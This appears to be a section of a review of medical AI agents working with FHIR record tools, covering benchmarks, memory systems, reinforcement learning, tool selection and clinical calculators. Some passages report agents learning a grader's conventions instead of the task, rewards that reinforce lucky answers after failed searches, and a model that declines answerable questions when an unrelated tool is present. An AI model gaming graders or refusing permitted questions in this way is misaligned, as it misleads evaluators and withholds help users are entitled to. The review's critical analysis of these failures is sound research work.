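A hospital can also put a layer of software between the agent and the record server. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built such a layer, called MedGuard, and tested it with deliberately faulty tools. The server might return another patient's result, leave out part of the history, fail briefly, or accept an order without confirming it. MedGuard checks that each reply refers to the right patient, fetches missing pages and repeats failed reads. If a write is not confirmed, it compares the matching records from before and after to determine whether the order went through.

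This last check addresses the duplicate potassium order that an agent might create after losing its connection. In 60 tests, the server carried out the write but its reply never arrived. An agent running on the small model Qwen3-8B created 51 duplicates when it followed an ordinary retry rule, five when it had no rule, and none with MedGuard.

Across nine configurations of small downloadable models, MedGuard raised the rate of safe success by 14 to 47 percentage points on tasks that each configuration could complete when nothing went wrong. Safe success means a correct answer, every required change to the record and no forbidden one. But some models made forbidden changes more often. Llama 3.1 8B made them in 174 of 202 tests that required an action, up from 125. This may be partly because an agent that gets further into a task has more opportunities to write something it shouldn't. MedGuard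 also relies on new orders being visible as soon as the server has stored them. When the researchers temporarily hid the order, as a slow server might, all four models they tested failed all 60 cases.

### Typed tools, a plan and two ambiguous tasks

In MedAgentBench v2, Chen and colleagues gave their agent typed tools for each FHIR operation, the calculator, the `finish` tool, and a long prompt with instructions to restate the task, write out a plan, identify any conditions and act only when all of them were met. With GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, the agent completed 91.0% of the MedAgentBench tasks, against 69.67% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 in the original trial. Since the model, the tools and the prompt all changed, the two scores don't show how much each contributed.

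Part of the remaining error came from two templates with unclear instructions, one of which is the potassium task. Its instruction is to order a replacement dose if the level is low and to "pair this order" with a blood test at eight the next morning. The agent planned the test for every patient, but the grader counted it as correct only for those who needed a replacement. The wording supports the grader's rule, since without an order there is nothing to pair the test with, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a person could misread it too. Elsewhere they describe the error as an unnecessary potassium order, which would be much more dangerous, but the plan they print contains only the extra blood test.

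In the other template, the agent must report a patient's last HbA1c value and its date, and order a new test if the result is more than a year old. Some patients have no HbA1c result. An agent could reason that a missing result is at least as good a reason to test as an old one, or that the condition does not apply because no result is more than a year old. For these patients, the agent sometimes placed the order and sometimes did not, but the grader required it.

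Chen and colleagues gave the agent a memory in place of the clarifying questions a new employee would ask, which the prompt prohibited. After a failed task, a language model received the instruction, the agent's response, the grader's output and the current prompt, and wrote one to three sentences of advice. The researchers used up to five failures per template and added the advice to the prompt for all later tasks. The success rate rose to 98.0%, and the agent completed every potassium and HbA1c task. If this rate and the earlier one both refer to all 300 tasks, the agent completed 21 more with the memory, fewer than the 30 tasks in a single template.

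### Did the memory teach medicine or the grading?

The rise from 91.0% to 98.0% would mean little if the memory only gave the agent the grader's interpretation of ambiguous sentences, and there is good evidence that this was at least part of what it did. The prompt for writing memories includes the evaluation function's output and instructs the model to consider what the function tests. The memory for the HbA1c task contains the grader's interpretation, which is to treat a missing result as more than a year old, return −1 and order the test. The researchers tested the agent on tasks they had not used to write memories, but tasks from the same template differ mainly in the patient, so the same interpretation applies to all of them.

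Even the prompt behind the 91.0% result seems to have been written with knowledge of the benchmark. Its instructions are that the agent should normally treat both actions as conditional in a request of the form "If X, then do Y, and also do Z", which is exactly the form of the potassium task. One of its sample answers is a number and a timestamp, the format that the HbA1c task requires.

Chen and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that the agent learned something more general. After they added the memory about HbA1c, the agent also stopped ordering unnecessary potassium tests, although no memory mentioned potassium. They suggest it had picked up the "vibe" of the instructions. This is possible, but they don't describe a comparison with an irrelevant memory of similar length. Any change to a prompt can alter a model's output, so it's hard to say whether the memory's content made the difference.

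An agent can learn local conventions without cheating. Whether to order an HbA1c test for a patient who has none on file, for example, is a matter of policy, which someone has to tell the agent. But the agent can also apply a memory from one correction to cases where nobody approved it, and this is quite likely here because the agent receives all its memories with every task. Counting a missing result as overdue is reasonable for a cheap blood test, but less so for a CT scan, where the agent should first check whether another hospital has already done one. Chen and colleagues want physicians to oversee the memories, and want each memory to carry a version and a link to the correction it came from.

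Chen and colleagues created 300 more tasks from ten new templates to test the agent on unfamiliar work. OpenAI's o3 model drafted the tasks, a physician selected the best, and a colleague who had not seen the tasks ran the agent without altering its logic. It completed 266 of them, or 88.67%. This is better evidence of general ability than the 98.0%, though the new instructions were less ambiguous than the old ones. Chen and colleagues also report only one score for the new tasks, rather than separate scores with and without memory.

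The failures on the new tasks include three instructive cases:

- The agent had to find duplicate orders for heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and discontinue the older one. It failed to do so. Chen and colleagues explain that it needed to issue a MedicationRequest for the same drug with the status "canceled". Their library has a tool for creating prescriptions but none for changing them. On an ordinary FHIR server, a second request would not alter the first, and the old heparin order would remain active.
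- When told to stop drugs that can disturb the heart rhythm, the agent canceled one order for ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug, and missed another. The second order had no code and named the drug only in free text.
- Asked for the average heart rate over the past six and twelve hours, the agent correctly found no data and answered −1. The grader wanted −1 twice and marked the answer wrong.

Some other failures may have been unrelated to the agent's reasoning. The tools returned at most 200 results per search to save tokens, while the grader checked the answers against up to 5,000.

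### Memories that hold general rules

Two other groups have tested memory on FHIR tasks. *FHIR-AgentEval* (Mokssit, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) contains 43 tasks that involve managing appointments and arranging genetic tests. A program checks both the agent's reply and the resulting state of the server, which the researchers can reset between tasks. They compared five configurations. Some could look up the FHIR specification on demand, and some had a long-term memory, built with or without the help of the specification. Memory consistently improved the success rate and reduced errors such as choosing the wrong tool or confusing resource types. On tasks the agent had not seen, the best configuration improved success by 9.1% over the baseline. With only 43 tasks, that is a gain of at most four tasks in a single pass.

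Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Locally Deployable Medical Agent via State Enhanced Logical Skills*, wanted to improve models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, so that patient data need not leave the building. Their system, SELSM (State-Enhanced Logical-Skill Memory), works in three stages:

1. The agent attempts each practice task several times in a simulated record system, usually three.
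2. A larger model, DeepSeek V3.2, judges every step. It writes a rule that explains why the step was right or how to correct it, leaving out patient numbers, web addresses and specific values.
3. During a new task, the system finds the five most similar past requests. Among their steps, it looks for the one closest to the agent's current situation and adds the corresponding rule to the prompt.

The first search is by request because many situations look alike across tasks. For example, a successful reply from the server might come just before a prescription in one task and just before a final answer in another. When the researchers removed this two-stage search, their best model's success rate dropped from 71.3% to 56.7%.

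SELSM was tested on MedAgentBench in March 2026, together with two earlier memory systems, ExpeL and A-Mem. The table gives the share of tasks each combination completed correctly.

| Model | No memory | A-Mem | ExpeL | SELSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.7% | 47.7% | 58.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.3% | 24.0% | 58.0% | 60.3% |
| GLM4-32B | 23.7% | 19.7% | 20.7% | 51.0% |

Every model did worse with A-Mem than with no memory. Yang and colleagues attribute this to A-Mem's use of raw transcripts from past tasks, which can be worded like a new task but require different steps. General rules avoid some of this confusion. GLM4-32B still ended 24.3% of its attempts with an invalid request, so rules can't make up for a model's inability to produce well-formed tool calls. One good rule may also be enough to solve dozens of MedAgentBench's near-identical tasks. The researchers have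 not tried the method on a second benchmark or in a real hospital.

They regard it as an improvement when an agent finishes with a wrong answer instead of stopping early. For a hospital, a wrong answer is often worse, because an attempt that stops early alerts the user and a wrong answer may not. Qwen3-30B-A3B without memory stopped early in 15% of its attempts and finished 36% with a wrong answer. With A-Mem, it finished every attempt, but 52% of the answers were wrong. Its success rate barely changed, and every failure was now a wrong answer that a user might not notice. SELSM also raised the completion rate to 100%, but it reduced wrong answers to 29%.

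The gain from stored skills has been smaller on real patients' records. *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* tested an agent with a library of clinical skills on 469 questions about 100 people with myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The agent's answers agreed with the experts' on 80.1% of the questions, compared with 75.8% for a model that received the full record in its prompt and had no agent loop.

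### Training a model on the record server

In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026) trained the model itself instead of adding a memory. Their model, Qwen3-8B, is small enough for a hospital to run locally. It practiced on FHIR-AgentBench questions with a retriever, a Python interpreter and a tool for submitting the answer, and had six turns per question. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with the correct one and gave a reward of 1 or 0. A physician who checked 424 of these judgments agreed with 96.2%.

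The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same question. The model makes eight attempts, and each receives a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to generate the text of the correct attempts, including their tool calls, and less likely to generate that of the wrong ones. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Two versions of the method that kept such questions reached 64% and 62%, while a third that left them out reached 77%.

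| Model | Answer correctness |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.3% |
| o4-mini | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.9% |
| GLM-5 | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 76.7% |

The trained model beat others many times its size, but it had practiced on the server that held the test records, with the same 100 patients. The other models had no earlier exposure to that server's conventions. Knorr and colleagues see this as the point of the training, because the model learns how a particular server stores its data. The scores therefore show what a hospital might gain by training a model on its own system, but they are not evidence that the model would reach 76.7% at another hospital. The comparison also leaves out the largest Claude and GPT models.

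Of the 424 test questions, 110 have an empty answer, so an agent that always replied "none" would score 26%, more than Qwen3-8B did before training. The model first learned to reply "none", then improved on questions that required data while losing some accuracy on the empty ones. The reward depends on the final answer and its format, so it also reinforces a correct "none" that follows a failed search, the kind of lucky answer that Cuturrufo and colleagues found. A reward that also depended on which records the agent had consulted would discourage this.

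Training also made the model more consistent. Before training, it answered 19.7% of the questions correctly in an average attempt, but its pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, was 47.2%. After training, these figures were 76.7% and 79.7%. The trained model got about a fifth of the questions wrong in all five attempts. A hospital that ran it five times and looked for disagreement among the answers would miss most of these errors.

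Many of the remaining errors involve the link that hid the famotidine prescription. The model has to fetch the MedicationRequests, note the drug's identifier and look it up among the Medication resources, but it sometimes leaves out the last step. Knorr and colleagues expect longer training to help. A simpler remedy would be a retriever that adds the drug's name to each prescription before the model reads it.

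## Experiments on the choice of tool

The trials in simulated record systems score whole tasks, so a failure may come from the choice of tool or from any later step. To study the choice of tool by itself, researchers mostly use general libraries of calendar, email and web tools, where they can add, rename or remove a tool and know which tool is correct.

### Seven ways to fail

| Failure | Clinical example | Does it raise an error? |
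|---|---|---|
| No call when one was needed | Asked for today's potassium, the model repeats a value from an old note | No |
| Needless call | Asked what creatinine measures, it searches the patient's record | No |
| Wrong tool | It looks for a blood pressure reading with the laboratory search | Rarely, because the search succeeds and returns nothing |
| Right tool, wrong arguments | It requests the right test for the wrong patient | Only if an argument breaks the schema |
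| Invented tool | It calls `cancel_prescription`, which the library does not contain | Yes |
| Stopping too early | It finds a low potassium level and ends without placing the order | No |
| Misread result | It reports 0.9 mmol/L of magnesium as 0.9 mg/dL | No |

Only a call to an invented tool reliably raises an error, because the application finds no function with that name. The other six mistakes can all happen without an error message. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) describes agents that invented tool names and agents that gave up after a first attempt when they could have reached the goal indirectly with the tools they had. Most models completed fewer tasks when they made more call errors. The errors may spoil the work, or hard tasks may cause both the errors and the failures.

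The mistake that appears in a log may result from an earlier one. If an agent picks the vital-signs search for a question about magnesium, the log may show a faulty argument, but correcting the argument would not fix the choice of tool. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) traced each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. It gave seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 48 single-call tasks with a library of 16 tools, and disturbed one part of the process at a time.

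| What the researchers altered | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.9% |
| Tool names and descriptions | 91.8% |
| The user's request | 77.3% |
| Signs of success or failure, such as a timeout | 68.8% |
| The content of the tool's reply | 45.5% |

When the request was indirect or contradictory, about 90% of the failures began with the wrong tool. Damaged tool replies hurt performance the most, but the 45.5% figure is partly an artifact, because the grading required the original answer even when the reply no longer contained enough evidence for it. In the hardest variant, the researchers deleted evidence from the reply, and the models succeeded in 14.2% of cases. A person who checked 60 of these replies could recover at least part of the answer in 68.3% of them, but in only 35% of the most heavily damaged ones. In a hospital, a model that receives such a reply should report that it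 is incomplete.

### Scores on general benchmarks

The best-known test of tool calls is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. It covers single calls, groups of calls, conversations and requests that none of the available functions fits. According to a review of the field, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), leading models choose well in single exchanges but do much worse when they have to keep track of earlier turns, plan many calls or decide whether to call anything at all. A dedicated function-calling mode does not always help. In one category with several functions, models using it made about 77.5 incorrect calls on average, compared with 21 for models that wrote their calls as ordinary text.

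*The Tool Decathlon* introduced Toolathlon, a test with longer tasks and 604 tools across 32 applications. In July 2026, Anthropic published results for a revised version with 108 tasks and three attempts at each. The table gives pass@1, pass@3 (at least one of the three attempts succeeds) and pass^3 (all three succeed).

| Model | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.6% | 87.0% | 73.1% |
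| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.9% | 88.0% | 71.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 79.3% | 86.1% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 84.3% | 65.7% |

Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 differ by less than one task. The scores cover the whole task, and Opus 5 failed a fifth of its attempts, so wrong tool choices can explain at most those failures. The agent program also affects the result. Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 are about three points above those on the public leaderboard, which counts attempts that never started as failures.

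Opus 5 did far worse on AutomationBench, completing 26.0% of the tasks. AutomationBench requires the agent to search for the right interface among those of 47 business applications, follow layered policy documents and avoid planted distractors. The score doesn't show which of these caused the failures, but a hospital's systems have all three.

### The size of the library

In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026) tested four models on 102 office tasks with a library of 100 tools. A typical task was to move a dentist appointment, which requires finding the event and then updating it. When the models could see all 100 tools, they completed 83% of the tasks on average, but the results varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite completed every task, Nova 2 Pro Preview completed 83%, and the older Claude 3.5 Haiku completed only 48%. The simulated tools had prepared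 replies only for certain calls, so a model could also fail by making a different call that would have worked with real tools.

A long list of tools may help large models. *InData* (2025) compared a full library of 100 data-analysis tools with a short list containing only the tools used in a verified solution. Large models did better with the full library, perhaps because it gave them other ways to reach the answer, while small models did better with the short list.

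A long tool list uses many tokens with any model. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) gives the example of 58 tools whose definitions took up about 55,000 tokens. Shortening the list leaves other problems unsolved. In *Live API-Bench* (2025), removing tools made the right choice more likely, but the best agent running on GPT-4o still completed only 71% of the tasks with 90% of the tools removed.

### Tools that resemble each other

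Similarity between tools can matter more than their number. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) offered a model the right tool together with up to four others, drawn either at random or from the tools closest in meaning to the right one.

| Tools offered | Right choice, random alternatives | Right choice, similar alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| 5 | 93.5% | 69.75% |

One similar tool on the list hurt the model's choice of tool more than four random ones did. Even when the model chose correctly, the arguments it passed to the tool were less accurate if similar tools were on the list.

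Suresh Babu and Iyer's results also suggest that a short list of tools does not guarantee success. One of their filters showed the model only tools whose inputs were already known, an average of 5.7 per step. The next correct tool always met this condition, yet the success rate fell to 65%, from 83% with the full library. They attribute the drop to tools that could run but did not advance the task. This explanation is incomplete, because the full library also contained those tools.

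### The wording and position of descriptions

Small changes to a tool's description can alter how often a model uses it. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) tested models with two versions of the same tool, adding to one description the claim that over 10,000 users worldwide trusted it. GPT-4.1 used the edited version in 56.8% of cases and the original in 45.3%. The claim had hardly any effect on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4.1 also preferred longer descriptions. Anyone who can edit a description can exploit such preferences, even without hiding an instruction in it.

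*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) reports how often models called a tool at all. On tasks about graphs, Microsoft's Phi-4 called the tool in 45%, 92% or 77% of attempts, depending on which of three descriptions it received. The position of the description also affected how often models called the tool. When the researchers moved it into the system message, which holds the application's general instructions, Qwen3-8B called the tool in every attempt at the tasks about molecules.

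The wording of the request had the largest effect. For Qwen2.5 72B, the call rate on the graph tasks varied by 99 percentage points depending on the wording. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed the clauses about answer format and ended every wording with the same sentence. An instruction such as "reply with a number only" could therefore affect whether an agent consults the record, so a hospital should repeat its tests after changing even a formatting rule.

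A tool's name matters most when its description is vague. *Live API-Bench* replaced every name with a meaningless label such as `func_12`. Performance fell by about 3% in a collection with detailed descriptions and to nearly zero in two collections of generic tools. Zheng and colleagues fixed a similar problem by printing a familiar name next to each altered one, which raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 21 to 30 out of 30. On tasks with unclear requests, they told the same model to reason more carefully about the arguments, but its score stayed at 21 out of 30 because most of those errors had begun with the choice of tool.

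Small models may choose tools more accurately when the tools' names suit the model. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), Llama 3.2 3B chose correctly among similar tools in 65.7% of cases when the researchers renamed the tools this way, compared with 45.3% when they rewrote the descriptions instead. Descriptions become more important as the library grows. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) tested lists of more than 150 tools and attributes much of the benefit of its rewritten descriptions to clear statements of what a tool does not cover and which values its parameters accept. For example, the description of a laboratory search could specify that it does not return vital signs.

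### Requests that no tool fits

In version 4 of the Berkeley leaderboard, 1,124 of the 5,106 items test whether a model refrains from calling an irrelevant function, according to EvalScope's *bfcl v4*. A model gets credit on these items for making no call, whether or not it could have answered the question itself.

In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested how an unhelpful tool affects a model's answers. They wrote 500 easy questions in ten fields and gave six models each question twice, once without tools and once with a related tool that could not answer it. For example, the models had to name the atmospheric layer that contains most weather, and the tool looked up the current weather.

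| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, tool available | Called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

Overall, correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Llama often called the useless tool. Flash-Lite usually made no call but declined to answer, apparently as if it were allowed to discuss only the tool's subject. It could identify an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed, but with the weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Flash-Lite would score almost perfectly on a benchmark that checks only for needless calls.

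A successful tool call earlier in the same conversation restored 410 of the 1,056 answers that the models had lost when the tool became available, but it also made them lose 232 others. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope worked better. It raised Flash-Lite from 23.4% to 64.4%, and the largest gain for any model was 45.6 percentage points. However, the instruction also made models use the tool somewhat less on questions that needed it. In a hospital, this drawback would outweigh the gain, because answering a question about a patient without opening the record is much more dangerous than declining a textbook question.

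### Searching the library first

When a library is too large to show in full, developers use tool retrieval, a search that narrows the library before the model chooses:

1. In advance, software indexes the name and description of every tool. A keyword search stores the words. A semantic search stores an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. When a request arrives, the software processes it the same way and ranks all the tools by how closely they match.
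3. It sends the model the schemas of the best matches, often a fixed number such as five.
4. The model chooses one of these tools and writes the arguments.

Two things have to go right for the agent to choose correctly:

P(right choice) = P(right tool is on the list) × P(model picks it, if it is on the list)

A longer list is more likely to include the right tool, but it tends to make the model less likely to pick that tool. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, measured both probabilities with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a keyword search and 370 functions from the Berkeley leaderboard. They compared fixed lists with a small program that moves down the search ranking and decides after each tool whether to stop. During training, the program receives a reward of log₂(N ÷ K) if the right tool is among the K it shows from a library of N, and nothing otherwise.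 With 370 tools, success earns 8.5 points for a list of one and 6.2 for a list of five, so the program learns to keep lists short when the first matches look good.

| Length of list | Right tool on the list | Claude picks it | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% |
| Variable, 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The list of five produced slightly more right choices overall, although Repantis and colleagues emphasize the rise from 87.1% to 93.1%. That comparison also favors short lists, because they tend to contain the right tool only when the request is easy. For the 23 requests whose right tool ranked second to fifth, Claude chose correctly 60.9% of the time from five tools. With the variable list, the right tool was present for 62.3% of these requests, and Claude then picked it 76.8% of the time, or about 48% overall.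 Some of Claude's errors may have been harmless, since the library includes both `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`.

In *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026), a semantic search over 121 tools cut the tokens for tool definitions by more than 99%, and its first match was correct 92.1% of the time. Retrieval can also improve the accuracy of more recent models. In *TRACER* (2026), three of four models chose better from five retrieved tools than from the full list of 128, and GPT-5.4 gained 4.7 points. On a banking test, however, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 did best with the full list.

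The most serious failure occurs when the search leaves out the right tool, because the model then can't choose correctly. Repantis and colleagues narrowed a library of 3,251 tools to 50 candidates for each request, and the right tool still ranked below fifth for 212 of 600 requests. A fixed list of five missed all of these. A variable-length list included 16.7% of the right tools ranked sixth to 20th and almost none of those ranked lower. Keyword search is especially vulnerable because a request may share no words with the right tool's description, as with "Is her potassium low?" and "Search one patient's laboratory results by code and date".

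How a model responds when the right tool is missing matters as much as how often the tool is missing. Claude had to pick a tool in this experiment, so the results don't show how often it would have declined. In a hospital, an agent might use the closest substitute. Chen and colleagues' agent faced a similar problem because it had no tool for canceling the heparin order. It would be safer to let the agent search again or see the full list of tools when nothing fits.

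Suresh Babu and Iyer compared keyword search with a filter based on the order of the steps. With the five best keyword matches, their models completed 61% of the tasks, and with ten they completed 72%, both below the 83% for the full library. In the other filter, each tool has a list of what it requires and what it produces. For a request to stop a patient's heparin, the chain might look like this:

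- `find_patient` requires a name and produces a patient number.
- `search_prescriptions` requires a patient number and produces an order number.
- `cancel_order` requires an order number and produces a canceled order.

The software finds the shortest chain of tools from what the agent knows to the goal and shows the model only the next tool in it. This raised success to 99% and cut the tokens per task from 24,569 to 2,405. But a model that sees only one tool no longer makes a choice, so the score mostly reflects the quality of the hand-written requirements and the planning software. The shortest chain also leaves out every check that the goal does not require. An agent that prescribes a drug would skip the allergy list unless someone had made checking it a requirement of the prescribing tool.

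### How much applies to a small clinical library

Clinical libraries are much smaller than these. The agents in MedAgentBench, MIRA and PhysicianBench had at most 14 tools, compared with 250 on the 28 servers of MCP-Bench, another general test. A current model can read 14 schemas at once, so a hospital has little to gain from searching for tools, which might leave out the right one. Search would be more useful if the hospital connected its agent to many MCP servers or offered hundreds of medical formulas as separate calculators. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that enlarging a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 did not reliably help. The researchers attribute this to near-identical tools, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions, which can push the right one off the list.

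The findings on similar tools are more relevant, because such tools hurt performance in *Mem2ActBench* even when the list held only two. Chen and colleagues' library has a similar pair, with separate searches for vital signs and laboratory results. Requests that don't fit the tool and the wording of its description also affected results when there was only one tool. But these effects vary so much in size between models that a hospital can't rely on figures from a general test and would have to measure them with its own model and tool descriptions.

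Most of these experiments also count all wrong choices equally. An unnecessary search takes a second or two, but a model that files a prescription instead of looking one up has changed the patient's treatment. Suresh Babu and Iyer, however, counted actions such as sending, updating or deleting that came too early. With all 100 tools visible, models averaged about three of these per 100 tasks. Nova 2 Lite had 11 per 100, although it completed every task.

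### Medical agents that learn which tools to trust

Choosing well also depends on how reliable a tool is, which its description may not state. *REFLECTOOL* (Liao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that keeps notes on each of its tools. It has 15 types of tools, including medical databases, calculators and a code interpreter. During practice, the agent attempts a task, compares its work with the correct answer and tries again. If the second attempt succeeds, it stores the steps and writes advice about each tool it used, such as checking one medical search tool's results against another source. On new tasks, it retrieves the steps from similar tasks it solved, and a verifier uses the advice either to revise each tool call or to pick the best of several candidate calls.

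The researchers tested the design on 18 medical tasks with Qwen2-72B, a model from 2024. It averaged 59.7% when the verifier picked among candidates. Reflexion, an earlier method in which the agent reflects on its mistakes, averaged 56.4%, and a plain agent loop with the same tools averaged 53.3%. In a trial on five tasks, removing the advice about individual tools lowered the average from 60.3% to 55.6%, so the advice seems to account for much of the gain. On tests of whether the model makes things up, Qwen2-72B did worse with tools, scoring 56.2% without them and 49.0% in the plain agent loop, while the smaller Qwen2-7B improved with tools.

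Shen, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-MedAgent*, gave an agent for chest X-rays an explicit trust label for each tool. After every case, the agent learns the correct answer and records whether each tool helped, did harm or was misused. A tool counts as trusted if it has helped in more than 70% of at least six uses and has never done direct harm. The label changes to "avoid" after at least ten uses if:

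(harmful uses + 0.5 × misuses) ÷ all uses > 0.60

With five harmful uses and three misuses out of ten, the result is 0.65, so the agent would avoid the tool. Every other tool gets the label "caution". Since a single harmful use rules out trust, most imperfect tools would probably get this label eventually, and it would then be of little help in choosing among them.

The agent also stores past cases and general diagnostic rules. Shen and colleagues tested these two kinds of memory without any tools, on multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays:

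| Configuration | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, no memory | 68% | 73% |
| No tools, no memory | 68% | 76% |
| No tools, with memory | 79% | 87% |

The specialist tools, which include image classifiers and programs that outline organs, did not help GPT-5 mini and slightly lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score. Memory added 11 points to each model's score without tools. Shen and colleagues conclude that a strong model may interpret images better without noisy tools but still needs tools for exact measurements, such as the size of a nodule.

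The advantage of memory may be smaller for new patients. The benchmark has 2,500 questions about 675 cases, so a stored answer could concern the same X-ray as a later question, and the researchers do not describe keeping such questions apart. They also left the trust labels for future work, so there is no evidence yet that the labels improve the choice of tool. Both medical designs need to be given the correct answers, ReflecTool during practice and Evo-MedAgent after every case. A hospital may learn the true diagnosis weeks later or never, and an agent that updates its trust in a tool from a wrong diagnosis would learn to avoid the wrong tools.

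## Experiments with medical calculators

A medical calculator has one correct output for each set of inputs, so researchers can check an agent's result immediately and trace where it went wrong. A diagnosis, by comparison, may take weeks to confirm. The agent has to choose a calculator that fits the question, find the inputs in the record, compute the result and interpret it. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a wrong answer without any visible error.

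### A kidney calculation step by step

The Cockcroft-Gault formula estimates creatinine clearance, a measure of how fast the kidneys filter the blood. Creatinine is a waste product from muscle that builds up when the kidneys work poorly. Doctors use the estimate to set the doses of drugs that leave the body through the kidneys. With age in years, weight in kilograms and creatinine in mg/dL, the formula is:

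clearance in mL/min = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine)

For women, doctors multiply the result by 0.85. An 80-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.2 mg/dL has a clearance of:

(140 − 80) × 60 ÷ (72 × 1.2) × 0.85 ≈ 35 mL/min

The table shows how this figure changes if the agent does one thing differently.

| What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 35 mL/min |
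| Leaves out the factor for women | 42 mL/min |
| Enters her weight in pounds (132) | 78 mL/min |
| Enters her creatinine in µmol/L (106) | 0.4 mL/min |
| Uses her adjusted weight, if she is 155 cm tall | 31 mL/min |
| Uses the CKD-EPI 2021 formula | 46 mL/min per 1.73 m² |

A clearance of 0.4 would mean that her kidneys had almost stopped working, so a simple check could catch the error. *LabFactory* (2026) describes a system with 55 clinical calculators, in which unit and plausibility checks flag inconsistent inputs and the model then extracts them again.

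The 78 is more dangerous because it is believable and makes a full dose seem safe for her. A range check on her weight would not help, since some people weigh 132 kg. The software needs the unit. A FHIR Observation has a separate field for it, so the application can convert the value before the calculator runs. *MeNTi* (2024) describes an agent with conversion tools for 237 medical units. But a weight that appears only in a doctor's note may have no unit.

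The last two rows contain no error in arithmetic. Adjusted weight is a compromise between a patient's actual weight and the ideal weight for her height, and some doctors use it for overweight patients. CKD-EPI is a different kidney formula, which ignores weight and scales the result to a standard body surface of 1.73 square meters. For a woman whose creatinine is above 0.7, the 2021 version gives:

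142 × (1.2 ÷ 0.7)^−1.2 × 0.9938^80 × 1.012 ≈ 46

Suppose a drug's label calls for a lower dose when the Cockcroft-Gault clearance is below 40, and a patient's clearance is below that limit but her CKD-EPI result is above it. An agent that compared the CKD-EPI result with the limit would leave her on the full dose, although both formulas had worked as intended.

### Computing the result

Early tests asked models to do everything from memory. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gave eight models 1,047 patient notes, each with a question that named one of 55 calculations. For most formulas, an answer within 5% of the reference counted as correct, but risk scores had to match exactly. By this standard, any answer from 33.6 to 37.2 would be correct for the woman above, but 42, the result of omitting the factor for women, would be wrong.

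GPT-4 did best, getting 20.8% of the questions right when it answered directly, 37.9% when it wrote out its steps, and 50.9% when the prompt included a worked example of the same calculation. Without the example, more than half of the errors for every model began with the wrong formula or scoring rule.

A code interpreter prevents arithmetic errors, but the model still has to supply the formula, as it does with Chen and colleagues' calculator in MedAgentBench v2. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) lists a published score of 48.5% for GPT-4 with code, slightly below its score with a worked example and no code.

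Krohn-Grimberghe then put the calculator's formula, inputs and scoring rules into the prompt. On the 1,100 questions of a corrected version of the benchmark, this raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, from 51.9% to 81.5%. Its successor, GLM-4.7, improved from 36.0% to 85.5% on a sample of 275 questions. Further instructions on how to work through the problem made little difference. Both models could also run Python, but nobody recorded how often they did. Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that GLM-4.6V had been using Python all along, which would explain why it scored so much higher than GLM-4.7 before the information was added to the prompt.

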